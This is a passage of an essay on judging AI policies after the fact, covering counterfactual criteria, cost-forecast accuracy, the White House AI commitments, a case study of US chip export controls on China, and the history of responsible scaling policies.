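Even with these methods, reviewers of a national or global policy still have to imagine an alternative history. The standard advice for doing so with some discipline is a set of six criteria from Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin's 1996 volume *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*. *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (Virmajoki 2020) reviews all six and accepts most of them with changes. Four of the criteria matter most for AI policy.

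Reviewers need to specify what they imagine changing when they remove a policy. Virmajoki gives the example of a kitchen without oatmeal. If nobody went shopping, there is probably no bread either, but if the children ate the oatmeal, there is still bread for breakfast. "Without the restriction" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean the same government minus one rule, or a government that never worried about the rival and so would also have spent less on its own research. Virmajoki prefers the first kind of change, in which only the factor in question differs. Reviewers also need to say which consequences of the restriction they are holding fixed, including whether allied countries that copied it would still have their own rules.

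**Little rewriting of history.** A scenario in which Napoleon has missiles is of little use because there is nothing to compare it with. It is easier to assess a rule that failed by one vote, or one that officials drafted and then dropped. Virmajoki argues that this criterion isn't universal, since an unlikely change can still reveal what caused an event. But it suits reviews of decisions, because they concern options that the decision makers really had.

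An estimate of what would have happened without a policy should state its causal claims, and those claims should be consistent with each other. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the 19th century without railways, partly because Americans would have invented the internal combustion engine earlier. Jon Elster objected that a theory of invention that predicts cars 50 years early should also predict railways. Critics of AI rules can make a similar mistake by saying that a testing rule was pointless because companies would have run the tests anyway, and also that the testing delayed their products by months. If the companies would have run the same tests without the rule, requiring the tests can't have caused the delay, though the paperwork might have.

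Virmajoki thinks Tetlock and Belkin ask too much here, because the links need not explain how the imagined change came about. If a colony of bacteria doubles every hour and has reached 4,000, we can say that a colony of 8,000 would have grown to 16,000 an hour later, even though this colony could not have had 8,000 at that point. Similarly, a reviewer can ask what would have happened if a government had not adopted a rule, without explaining why the government would have decided against it.

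Claims about what would have happened can have testable implications. If a rival caught up by copying published methods, for example, its lag should have shrunk most in the areas where researchers publish most. Virmajoki doubts that such tests can settle much, because a prediction may fail when some other assumption is wrong, and the answer may arrive long after officials need it. Virmajoki therefore recommends mapping several possible histories, each based on a different theory.

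A range of possible histories is more useful if each has a probability. Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, interviewed 15 experts and sorted American opinion on China into four schools of thought. They estimated how likely each school thought five possible futures were, then how those forecasts would shift under four changes to the past. Even the school most in favor of Taiwanese military spending would have lowered its forecast of a Chinese military attack within ten years only from 39% to 32% if Taiwan had prepared more. Other supposed turning points also made little difference to the forecasts.

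This pilot study measures people's beliefs, which may be wrong, and the researchers estimated the schools' probabilities from interviews and writings. It can still help a policy review by showing where the two sides disagree. In the invented restriction, supporters who give an 80% chance to a lag of 2 months would expect a gain of 2.8 months, while critics who give it a 20% chance would expect a loss of 0.8 months. Both sides could then look for evidence about that probability. The same disagreement underlies much of the argument over US chip controls.

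### Comparing results with the forecast

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared the direct costs of 25 environmental and workplace safety rules with earlier forecasts. The forecast of total cost was too high for 12 rules and too low for 6.

Such results, which people often cite as a sign that regulators exaggerate costs, are weaker evidence than they look, because even if errors were equally likely in both directions, at least 12 out of 18 would be overestimates about 12% of the time. Harrington and colleagues also found that total costs were often lower than forecast because the rules had cut emissions less than forecast, which suggests that the benefits were smaller too. They attribute these forecasting errors to incomplete compliance and to the difficulty of setting the baseline, the forecast of what would happen without the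 rule. Where the cost of each unit of reduction was lower than forecast, unexpected innovation seems to have been an important reason.

Forecasts of what AI rules will cost face the same problems, probably to a greater degree, because the technology changes faster. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) drew on peer-reviewed studies of 13 major rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency. Most of the studies examined how firms had complied. Reviewers of an AI law could also start by checking whether developers complied in the way officials had expected.

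A forecast helps most if it includes both the baseline and the result with the policy. Suppose officials in the invented case had predicted a lag of 4 months without the restriction and 9 with it, an effect of 5 months. The observed lag of 6 months is 3 short of their forecast. If the lag would really have been 2 months without the restriction, the restriction added 4. The officials therefore underestimated the rival by 2 months and overestimated the restriction's effect by 1. A reviewer who had only the forecast of 9 would attribute the whole 3-month shortfall to the restriction.

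### Compliance and effect

Reviewers often report compliance instead of estimating a policy's effect, because compliance is easier to observe. In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting their weights (parameters). In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

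The scores measure public evidence of compliance. A company got a zero if the researchers found no adequate document, even if it had done the work. For protecting model weights, where secrecy can be prudent, 11 of the 16 companies got zero. High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images, but eight earned full marks because they made no models of that kind.

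Wang and colleagues also found that the seven companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. They suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the commitments could have had more effect on the later group, despite its lower scores. For example, if the early group would have scored 65% without signing and the later group 20%, the commitments would have added 4 points to the early group's average and 25 to the later group's.

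Every company published information about its models' capabilities. Wang and colleagues think the market clearly rewards such disclosure, so the commitments may have added nothing in this area. A low score may mean that a company never carried out the idea, rather than that the idea does not work.

Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to meet a commitment, for example six months after making it, partly to clarify whether they changed their behaviour. Such reports would be more informative if they included plans from before the signing. If a company had already budgeted for a security programme in early 2023, its later compliance would be little evidence that the White House commitments had an effect. If it had rejected the programme that spring and approved it in August, citing the commitments, a reviewer would have nearly conclusive evidence that they influenced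 the decision.

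## Worked example: US controls on exporting AI chips to China

The invented restriction in the last section has a real counterpart. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Department of Commerce that licenses sensitive exports, barred American companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence, which it would normally refuse. The US government has tightened and loosened the rules several times since. Commentators have called them both a success and a failure, sometimes citing the same event.

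### Aims and expected costs in 2022

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, gives military and human rights reasons for the controls. According to the Bureau, China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. The Bureau wanted to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips for these purposes.

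Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had announced the broader aim of keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, arguing that it was no longer enough for the US to stay a couple of generations ahead (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

Judging these aims requires different evidence. A strong Chinese chatbot is relevant to Sullivan's aim but is weak evidence about weapons design. Checking Sullivan's aim also requires an estimate of what would have happened without the controls.

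The only burden the Bureau published an estimate for was an extra 1,700 licence applications a year, which at its figure of 29.4 minutes each comes to about 830 hours of paperwork. It prepared no economic analysis, because US law does not require one for such a rule. Yet large losses for American companies were easy to foresee. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis by Gregory Allen of the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that the American chip designer Nvidia accounted for 95% of AI chip sales in China.

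Three weeks after the rule appeared, Alan Estevez, who ran the Bureau, answered questions about it in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). He said that "we do not balance trade with national security". He expected China to try to get round the rules and thought they would slow its efforts to make its own chips, not end them. He also expected allies to adopt similar rules soon. Asked whether officials had assessed the risk of foreign companies removing American parts from their products, he said they always did. Those assessments would help a reviewer, but the published rule contains no forecast of China's progress with or without the controls.

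### Where the idea came from

Researchers had proposed parts of the policy before 2022. Saif Khan's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021), a paper for a Georgetown University think tank, recommended that the US and its allies refuse to sell China the most advanced chipmaking tools and materials. China would then have to keep importing advanced chips, which would give the allies some control over how it used them. Khan wanted to block the chips themselves only for dangerous or abusive uses, and otherwise to "broadly permit chip exports to China for peaceful, commercial uses". He later joined the staff of the National Security Council.

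The October 2022 rule went further by restricting advanced AI chips for every buyer in China. According to Allen, officials gave up on separating military from commercial customers because China has a policy of making commercial technology available to its armed forces and an earlier attempt to separate the two had failed. In 2015 the US stopped Intel from selling high-end processors to a Chinese military university, but the university bought them through shell companies and kept building supercomputers with them. Someone who thinks the US should have kept selling chips to ordinary Chinese companies is therefore criticising the officials' choice, not Khan's proposal.

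### What people predicted

According to Allen, the critics' main argument was that the controls would help the companies they were meant to hold back. Chinese chip designers needed more customers to compete with Nvidia, but could not attract them without competitive chips. A ban on Nvidia's best chips would give them those customers. Allen thought this was a sound objection to banning chips alone. But the October rule also cut China off from American chip design software, chipmaking tools and the parts needed to build such tools, so Chinese designers would gain customers but have no factory able to make competitive chips.

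Much therefore depended on whether the controls on tools would hold. War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* warned that foreign companies would replace American suppliers unless their governments joined in. An unnamed senior official, quoted in a news report reposted by Prasashan, also said that the controls would lose effectiveness without other countries and could harm American technology leadership. In June 2023, East Asia Forum's *US chipping away at global semiconductor supply chains* added that companies might design American technology out of their products, as makers of communications satellites had done after earlier controls.

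An article in BusinessLIVE (2022) predicted within a week of the rule that Chinese chipmakers would try to make advanced chips with older machines. This was a safe forecast, because SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had already done so on a small scale. Some supporters of the rule expected the older machines to be a dead end. ChinaTalk's *A Bombshell For U.S.-China Tech Relations* forecast that China could not make chips of the 7-nanometre generation (smaller numbers are newer) in large numbers without American technology "for perhaps a decade or more".

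Both predictions were partly right. SMIC has since reached the 5-nanometre class, but an article published by the Asia Society estimates that its process costs 40% to 50% more than that of the Taiwanese market leader, TSMC. SMIC also reportedly gets about a third as many working chips from each batch as TSMC does. It is unclear whether this refutes the forecast, because the forecast did not define "large numbers".

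Allen also pointed out that the rule did not cover Chinese companies' overseas data centres, which could therefore buy American chips, and that the Bureau lacked the money and staff to catch smugglers. Khan's 2021 paper had already listed controls on access to rented computing power as an option. Officials could therefore have known in October 2022 about two of the main ways round the controls, and reviewers can fairly criticise them for these gaps.

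### A policy with several versions

A fair verdict also has to name the version of the policy that it concerns.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US requires licences, which it normally refuses, for AI chips above two performance thresholds and for advanced chipmaking tools |
| October 2023 | It extends the rule to chips that had stayed just below a threshold, and tightens the limits on tools |
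| December 2024 | It restricts the fast memory that AI chips need |
| January 2025 | It requires chip factories to check their customers, and announces a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration scraps in May |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that the US will license sales of Nvidia's H200 and some other advanced chips |
| January 2026 | The Bureau replaces its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review |
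| November 2026 | The US requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies |

The first tightening corrected a mistake in the 2022 rule, which applied only to chips that both calculated very fast and exchanged data with other chips very fast. Nvidia responded to that rule with the H800, which calculated as fast as its banned H100 but had a slower connection. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim write that the Department of Commerce noticed the problem within a month but took until October 2023 to fix it. Similarly, plans to restrict memory became public in July 2024, and Chinese companies stockpiled it in the five months before the rule.

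The loosening in 2025 and 2026 brought the policy closer to Khan's original proposal, since China could again buy good commercial chips while the limits on chipmaking tools remained. The November 2026 rule then tightened the controls to cover data centres that let Chinese companies use advanced chips without importing them. Khan and Allen had each pointed towards this gap years earlier.

### One model, opposite readings

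On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through problems step by step. It came close to OpenAI's o1 on tests of science, mathematics and programming. DeepSeek estimated that training V3, the model it built R1 on, cost about $5.6 million, not counting the chips, the data centre or the staff. A week after the release, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day.

Some commentators took R1 as proof that the controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that scarcity had forced Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently, so the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI. This argument assumes that without the controls, Chinese engineers would have had plenty of chips, felt less pressure to use them efficiently, and made slower progress.

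A low training cost is weak evidence for this, because training gets cheaper everywhere. According to Lin and Heim, the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months for 12 years, and hardware doubles in performance for the same price every two years. DeepSeek released V3, which Lin and Heim rate as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4, 21 months after GPT-4. Over that time, the two trends together would cut the cost by a factor of

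2^(21/8) × 2^(21/24) ≈ 11

A model that first cost $100 million to train would then cost about $9 million, with or without export controls. The $100 million is only an illustration, but with that starting point, DeepSeek's reported cost is less than a factor of two below the expected cost. Scarcity might explain that gap, though some of it could come from what DeepSeek counted as training cost.

Lin and Heim saw R1 as a reason for stricter controls. DeepSeek reported training V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Lin and Heim argued that a well-drafted rule in 2022 would have made it harder for DeepSeek to train V3. If the US had banned the H800 from the start, DeepSeek would have had to use a chip like Nvidia's later H20, whose computing performance is 6.7 times lower than the H100's. But DeepSeek also had a cluster of 10,000 powerful Nvidia chips bought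 before the controls, and might have smuggled or rented others, so the ban could have delayed V3 by much less than the factor of 6.7 suggests.

A third reading appeared the day before the Brookings article. In *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, Ball (2025) argued that export controls were never likely to stop one Chinese company from matching a particular test score. DeepSeek had probably used distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), since V3's outputs often described it as an OpenAI model. Ball thinks the controls make sense as an attempt to deny China an "AI computing ecosystem", meaning enough chips to serve AI to millions of people. The counterfactual here is that China trains similar models but can also run them on a far larger scale.

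Ball may be right about what the controls can achieve, but that differs from the aim the Bureau published in 2022, which concerned military uses and surveillance. It also differs slightly from Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead. Defenders may adopt a better aim later as long as they say so, because if they could change the aim without saying so, no result would ever have to count as a failure.

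R1 is strong evidence that the 2022 threshold was badly drawn, because it shows what a skilled team could do with the chips the threshold allowed. It is weaker evidence about controls without that flaw. Ball's argument also implies that a strong Chinese model was likely by early 2025 whether or not the controls were sound. If so, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and R1 should barely change anyone's opinion of the original decision. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", which suggests the controls did hinder the company, though Liang had an interest in seeing them lifted.

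### The verdicts of 2026

The dispute revived in the spring of 2026, after the US had agreed to license the H200. According to the Asia Society article, the controls were working and Washington should keep them. China had wanted its own chip industry since 2014, so the controls did not create that ambition, but they forced Chinese companies to use worse chips while the industry was growing fast. Zhipu AI, for example, had to cap new sign-ups for its coding product at 20% of their earlier level because its servers could not handle the demand. This assessment relies on the assumption that, without the controls, Chinese companies would have bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and sold AI services around the world, while Beijing spent as much on self-sufficiency as it does now.

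Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power but expects them largely to fail. The London think tank argues that developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms, that smugglers undermine enforcement, and that countries will gain more from using AI widely than from building the best model. This argument assumes that Chinese models would have been about as good without the controls, because hardware matters less than it did. DeepSeek's efficiency alone does not show this, because, as Lin and Heim point out, a company with more chips can use the same efficient methods to train a stronger model.

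In May 2026 the Internet Governance Project, a research group that favours open markets, reached the harshest verdict, arguing that the controls drive China away from American suppliers and cost American companies more than Chinese ones. In its counterfactual, China would have kept relying on American chips and tools, and so would have stayed open to American pressure and profitable for American companies.

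The Asia Society and Internet Governance Project articles therefore disagree mainly about what Beijing would have done anyway. Views also differ within institutions. The Asia Society article criticises Paul Triolo, from the same organisation, for wanting to loosen the controls. CSIS published both Allen's praise of the 2022 rule and *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, which warns against relying on export restrictions alone.

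### Current figures

The figures below are the best available estimates of China's position in chips, chipmaking and computing power. None measures the effect of the controls, because none compares China's position with what it would have been without them.

| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Computing performance of Nvidia's H20, made for China, against the H100 | 6.7 times lower | RAND |
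| Gain from Huawei's first AI chip to its 2022 successor | 1.2 times, against about 3 times between generations at leading companies | RAND |
| Cost of SMIC's 5-nanometre-class process against TSMC's | 40% to 50% higher | Asia Society |
| China's total computing capacity, end of 2025 | 1,590 exaflops (billions of billions of calculations a second) | Internet Governance Project |
| Chinese tool makers' share of the Chinese market | 35% in 2025, up from 25% in 2024 | Internet Governance Project |

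CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, has the most detailed estimate of the number of AI chips in each country. It projected that by the end of 2025 the US would have 14.3 million and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. The American chips are also more powerful on average, so the gap in computing power is wider. The Chinese total consists of 2.7 million chips that Nvidia modified for China and 1.9 million that Huawei would make in 2024 and 2025.

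The second number is very uncertain. In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), Christopher Miller, a historian of the chip industry, cites testimony by the US Commerce Secretary that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. If Huawei had supplied only that many in total, the ratio would be about five to one. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as domestic, because Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through a shell company. But Harithas leaves out smuggled chips, and adding a million of them would lower the ratio to about 2.6 to one.

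Miller judged in July 2025 that Chinese and American models were fairly evenly matched on benchmarks (standard tests of ability). In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the strongest American ones. The exact lag depends on the test, and developers may hold back stronger models, so comparing released models can be misleading.

National averages may also matter less than they seem to. Harithas argues that China needs only one laboratory with enough chips to keep up. By that standard, China could already match training runs on 100,000 chips, and perhaps on several times as many. Harithas expects this approach to fail if a single leading model requires millions of chips by 2030. The controls could therefore have little visible effect for years and a large one later. They could also never have a large effect, if developers find ways to use fewer chips.

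### What distorts the comparison

Chinese companies bought 790,000 H800 chips before the 2023 ban and hoarded chipmaking tools before the 2022 rule, and DeepSeek already had 10,000 older chips. Stockpiles delay the effect of any control, so early assessments will tend to underestimate it. But each announcement also encourages companies to buy more before a rule begins, and reviewers should count that against slow rule-making.

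The scale of smuggling is unknown, though the Asia Society article mentions one American indictment concerning $2.5 billion of equipment. Smuggling makes Chinese progress look less dependent on American chips than it is. Smuggled chips are also more expensive and riskier to get. In The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire The China Innovation Paradox*, an analyst named Sanders argues that the controls impose a large extra cost on Chinese AI even at the current level of smuggling.

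Rented computing power has a similar effect on the comparison. The Internet Governance Project cites a Reuters report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was working with a company in Malaysia on a project with about 36,000 of Nvidia's advanced B200 chips. Models trained in such places count as Chinese successes, but the chips remain outside China and Washington can try to cut off access, as it does in the November 2026 rule.

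Reviewers can use the rule to test how much American chips matter. If a Chinese developer that rents most of its computing power abroad lost that access and then took twice as long between major releases, American chips would seem to matter much more to Chinese progress than critics of the controls suppose. Release dates are public, so a reviewer could fairly easily compare their timing over the next two years with the timing before the rule. The result will be hard to interpret if the US also manages to restrict distillation, since either measure could explain a slowdown.

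Distillation is the hardest of these influences to measure. Ball infers that DeepSeek used it because V3's outputs have identified the model as OpenAI's, but those outputs do not show how much distillation helped. If it helped a great deal, Chinese developers' progress would depend partly on American models, so a short lag between the two countries' models would not show that Chinese developers could keep up alone. It would also mean that chip controls leave open a cheaper way to catch up.

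American companies spend far more on data centres than Chinese ones, and would probably have more chips even if the US had never restricted sales. If China would have had 6 million AI chips without the controls, the controls reduced its total by 1.4 million; if it would have had 10 million, they reduced it by 5.4 million. Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but DeepSeek grew out of a wealthy hedge fund, so it is a poor guide to other companies. China also faced obstacles other than a lack of chips. Miller cites media reports that up to 80% of its AI chips may be idle, partly because state-owned firms run their data centres badly.

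China's drive for chip self-sufficiency began before the October 2022 rule, which matters most to the claim that the controls backfired. China announced its large chip subsidies in 2014. CSIS's *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* places the decisive turn in April 2018, when the US imposed severe export controls on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. If that is correct, earlier American export controls strengthened Beijing's resolve, and the October 2022 rule can be blamed only for whatever it added.

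The controls may have added most to China's chip drive in chipmaking tools. Khan reported that factories got 65% of an early $12.7 billion round of Chinese subsidies and chip designers 17%, while tools and materials got only 8%. Chinese tool makers had less than 15% of their home market before the US controls and 35% in 2025. China's earlier drive had neglected tools, so it can't easily explain such a fast rise. This is the best evidence that the controls backfired, but it is not conclusive, because the starting share was low and the government pushed buyers towards domestic suppliers.

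### The claims side by side

| Claim | Assumed counterfactual | Evidence | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity made Chinese AI more efficient (Brookings) | With plenty of chips, Chinese engineers would have economised less and progressed more slowly | V3's low training cost, most of which fits the long-term trend | Proof that Chinese developers became efficient faster than equally skilled teams with more chips |
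| R1 showed that the rules were too weak (RAND) | An H800 ban in 2022 would have held DeepSeek back | DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s | Records showing that DeepSeek could have trained V3 on older, smuggled or rented chips with little delay |
| The controls are working (Asia Society) | Chinese companies would have had far more chips, and Beijing's drive for self-sufficiency would have been the same | Overloaded servers, SMIC's high costs | Proof that better use of China's idle chips would have ended the shortages |
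| Chips are no longer a lasting chokepoint (Chatham House) | Chinese models would have been about as good without the controls | DeepSeek's efficiency, smuggling | A marked slowdown at Chinese developers that lose overseas computing power |
| The controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency (Internet Governance Project) | Chinese companies would have kept buying American | The growing share of Chinese tool makers | Chinese plans from before 2022 that already set similar targets for tools |
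| The controls have slowed Chinese chipmaking (AI Frontiers) | SMIC would have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips | Huawei's low output, reliance on chips from Taiwan | SMIC reaching TSMC's costs without the newest machines |

The last of these claims has the most carefully stated counterfactual. Miller starts from the Dutch government's decision, under US pressure, to block the sale to SMIC of an extreme ultraviolet machine, which prints the finest patterns on chips. Without that decision, SMIC would have received its first machine in 2019. This starting point is easy to accept because little else about history has to change.

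The steps that follow are less certain. Miller thinks that SMIC would probably have bought many more machines, that Beijing would have increased its support, and that SMIC would then have produced more advanced AI chips than any company except TSMC. If each step was 80% likely given the one before, the whole sequence had about a 51% chance. Even a weaker version of this scenario would mean that the controls on tools had a substantial effect. But the campaign to block the machine began in 2018, so most of this effect is due to the earlier policy, and an assessment of the October 2022 rule can credit it only with what it added.

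### Was the bet reasonable?

The direction of the policy was defensible given what officials knew in October 2022. They had watched AI improve as developers used more computing power, they had seen targeted restrictions fail in 2015, and the US and its allies controlled chipmaking tools that China could not soon replace. They had also considered the main objection, that a ban on chips would help Chinese chipmakers, and had added the controls on tools partly to address it.

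The case for how the US imposed the controls is weaker. The Bureau published no estimate of lost sales and no forecast of how far the rule would set China back. It left a gap in the rule's threshold, noticed it within a month and closed it after a year. Estevez said the US acted before its allies because the rule was ready and the government wanted to show commitment. Japan and the Netherlands soon imposed similar controls, so the gamble on the allies largely succeeded. This is modest evidence that Estevez judged their intentions well, but a reviewer would need the records of the talks with them to know whether it was foresight or luck.

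Khan's narrower plan was a serious alternative, and the choice between it and the broader controls depended on whether Beijing would have diverted commercial chips to its army. The 2015 case supports the officials on this point. The strongest criticism of them is that they relied on an agency with too little money and staff to enforce an ambitious rule, a weakness Allen described within days of the announcement.

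### Did it have an effect?

The controls on tools have very probably held back Chinese chipmaking, though reviewers can't yet say how much of this is due to the 2022 rule and how much to earlier restrictions. The controls on chips have probably reduced China's computing power, by an unknown amount. Their effect on the quality of Chinese models has been harder to detect, and distillation, rented chips and old stock could be hiding it. Some Chinese developers will lose rented chips under the November 2026 rule, and the release dates of their models should be better evidence of this effect than anything DeepSeek did in 2025.

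There is more agreement about Chinese influence abroad. Miller found only one announced plan to install Huawei's AI chips in another country, a deal for 3,000 chips in Malaysia that the Malaysian government later retracted. Huawei had too few chips to sell, as expected under Ball's version of the policy. That could change if Chinese companies buy H200s for use at home, leaving more Huawei chips for export, as the Asia Society article warns.

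People outside the two governments can say little about whether the rule achieved the aim the Bureau put first, which was to hinder weapons design, military planning and surveillance. The public evidence concerns commercial chips, chatbots and market shares. A military programme may need far fewer chips than a company serving millions of users, so the controls could have held back Chinese companies and still have failed in their official purpose.

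### Was it worth it?

The known costs fall on American companies and are large but poorly measured. The Internet Governance Project cites an estimate by Federal Reserve economists that export controls reduced the market value of affected American companies by $158 billion and that of Chinese targets by $18 billion. These figures cover all controls since 2010, not just those on AI chips, and they measure investors' expected losses. The costs also include any extra progress China makes in tools because of the controls.

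The value of a US lead in AI depends above all on when AI becomes powerful enough for the lead to matter. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* discusses whether transformative AI will arrive within two or three years or take a decade or more. China will still be short of chips if it comes soon, but if it comes late, China may have its own chips by then, and the US will have lost a market and its influence over a customer.

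A simple calculation shows how this divides the two sides. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that the controls are worth 3 if powerful AI arrives while they still hold China back, and cost 1 if it arrives after China has become self-sufficient. They also cost American companies 0.5 in either case. If q is the chance of an early arrival, the controls are worth having when

3q − (1 − q) − 0.5 > 0

which means when q is above 37.5%. Someone who thinks early arrival has a 20% chance should oppose the controls, and someone who puts it at 60% should support them, even if they agree about everything else. They may also disagree about the 3, because a lead of a few months might be decisive or might make no difference.

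Sullivan called the decision to sell the H200 to China "nuts", while Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defended it on the ground that AI progress had levelled off. AI has advanced rapidly since then, so that defense no longer holds, and q should be higher than the article assumed. But selling H200s also reduces what the remaining controls can achieve, and faster AI progress does not make leaky controls more effective. It is still unclear whether the benefits of the whole policy since 2022 have outweighed its harms. That depends on how long China's chip shortage lasts and what the US does with its lead in the meantime.

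## Separate the idea from its execution: responsible scaling policies

The US government has rewritten its chip controls several times without abandoning them. In February 2026, however, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped the best-known promise in its responsible scaling policy, which was to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. A company can drop a promise for reasons that have little to do with the idea behind it, so this change doesn't by itself prove that such policies failed, as many people concluded.

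### Theory failure and implementation failure

An idea can fail because it doesn't work even when people carry it out (a theory failure) or because nobody carries it out properly (an implementation failure). Suppose a city plans a network of cycle lanes to get more people cycling. If it builds every lane and nobody uses them, the planners were wrong about what keeps people from cycling. If it builds only a third of the lanes, and those stop short of the busiest junctions, the empty lanes are little evidence of whether the full plan would have worked.

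Supporters of a failed idea can abuse this distinction by insisting that nobody tried the real version. But anyone proposing an idea should consider whether people will carry it out, so a foreseeable implementation failure counts against the idea. For example, a plan that works only if companies act against their own interests for years is a poor plan, unless it includes a way to make them do so.

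A reviewer can separate the two failures by asking:

1. Did people carry out the idea as its authors proposed?
2. Did the conditions hold that the authors said the idea needed?
3. Did the expected mechanism operate before anyone changed the policy?

If all the answers are yes and the results are still poor, the theory was wrong. If a stated condition failed, the idea is largely untested, but the reviewer should ask how likely it had seemed that the condition would hold.

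The end of a policy is an outcome that reviewers can easily misread. A voluntary safety policy burdens the company that adopts it, while most of the benefits go to other people, so companies will drop some sound policies. Suppose they drop 40% of sound policies and 60% of unsound ones, and a reviewer is 60% sure that a policy was sound. By Bayes' rule, learning that the company dropped it should lower the reviewer's confidence only to 50%. A policy's survival can also mislead reviewers, because a company has no reason to drop a policy that never requires it to do anything difficult.

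### The 2023 proposal

The idea comes from *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) by METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. METR wanted each developer to publish which abilities its current safeguards could handle and what it would do if a model went beyond them. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, the developer would have to block such help before letting anyone use the model, and secure the model against theft before building others like it. A developer that could not improve its safeguards quickly enough would pause.

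METR hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium on AI and people who thought it was too early to worry, since development would stop only if tests found danger. It also hoped companies would learn which safeguards to work on first and that their experience would help governments write rules based on similar tests.

The proposal depended on accurate tests, and METR warned that the science of such tests was very new. It also worried that cautious companies might slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead. To limit this risk, it suggested an escape clause that would let a company continue if its competitors were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would then have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

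METR's page now also includes a prediction that voluntary commitments will not be enough. METR added this on 26 October 2023, a month after publication, because some readers feared that people would treat RSPs as a substitute for regulation. In the original text, which *Responsible Scaling Policies* preserves, METR introduced RSPs as "one of the most promising paths forward". METR still deserves credit for the caveat, which it wrote long before events bore it out.

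### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic (2023) published the first such policy on 19 September, with METR's advice. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate alone. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for a model's level, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

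Anthropic's policy was stricter than METR's proposal in one respect, because Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state coming close to causing a global catastrophe. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally". But when it announced the policy, Anthropic called the commitments its "current best guess" and said it would almost certainly have to correct course.

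| Version | Promise about pausing | When Anthropic could relax it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Pause training or delay release whenever safeguards fall behind | In an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 | Not train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | If a competitor passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Not applicable: Anthropic keeps its existing safeguards, but stronger ones depend largely on competitors |

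### Did companies carry out the idea?

Anthropic carried out much of its responsible scaling policy. In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), it reported that about 8% of its employees were working on security or related areas. In May 2025 it activated the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed a low risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards include classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers.

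Anthropic did less to prepare for higher safety levels. In 2023 it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the company later set thresholds for more dangerous abilities but never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards.

Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks, but most of the frameworks were weaker. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts by someone who worked on METR's proposal, rates OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's as the next best, though substantially less strict than Anthropic's. Many companies did not mention ending the use of a dangerous model.

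Laws followed the same pattern. California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, but lawmakers have not come close to requiring companies to pause when their safeguards fall short. METR had claimed only that widespread adoption of high-quality policies would significantly reduce the risk, and that adoption never happened.

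### Did the conditions hold?

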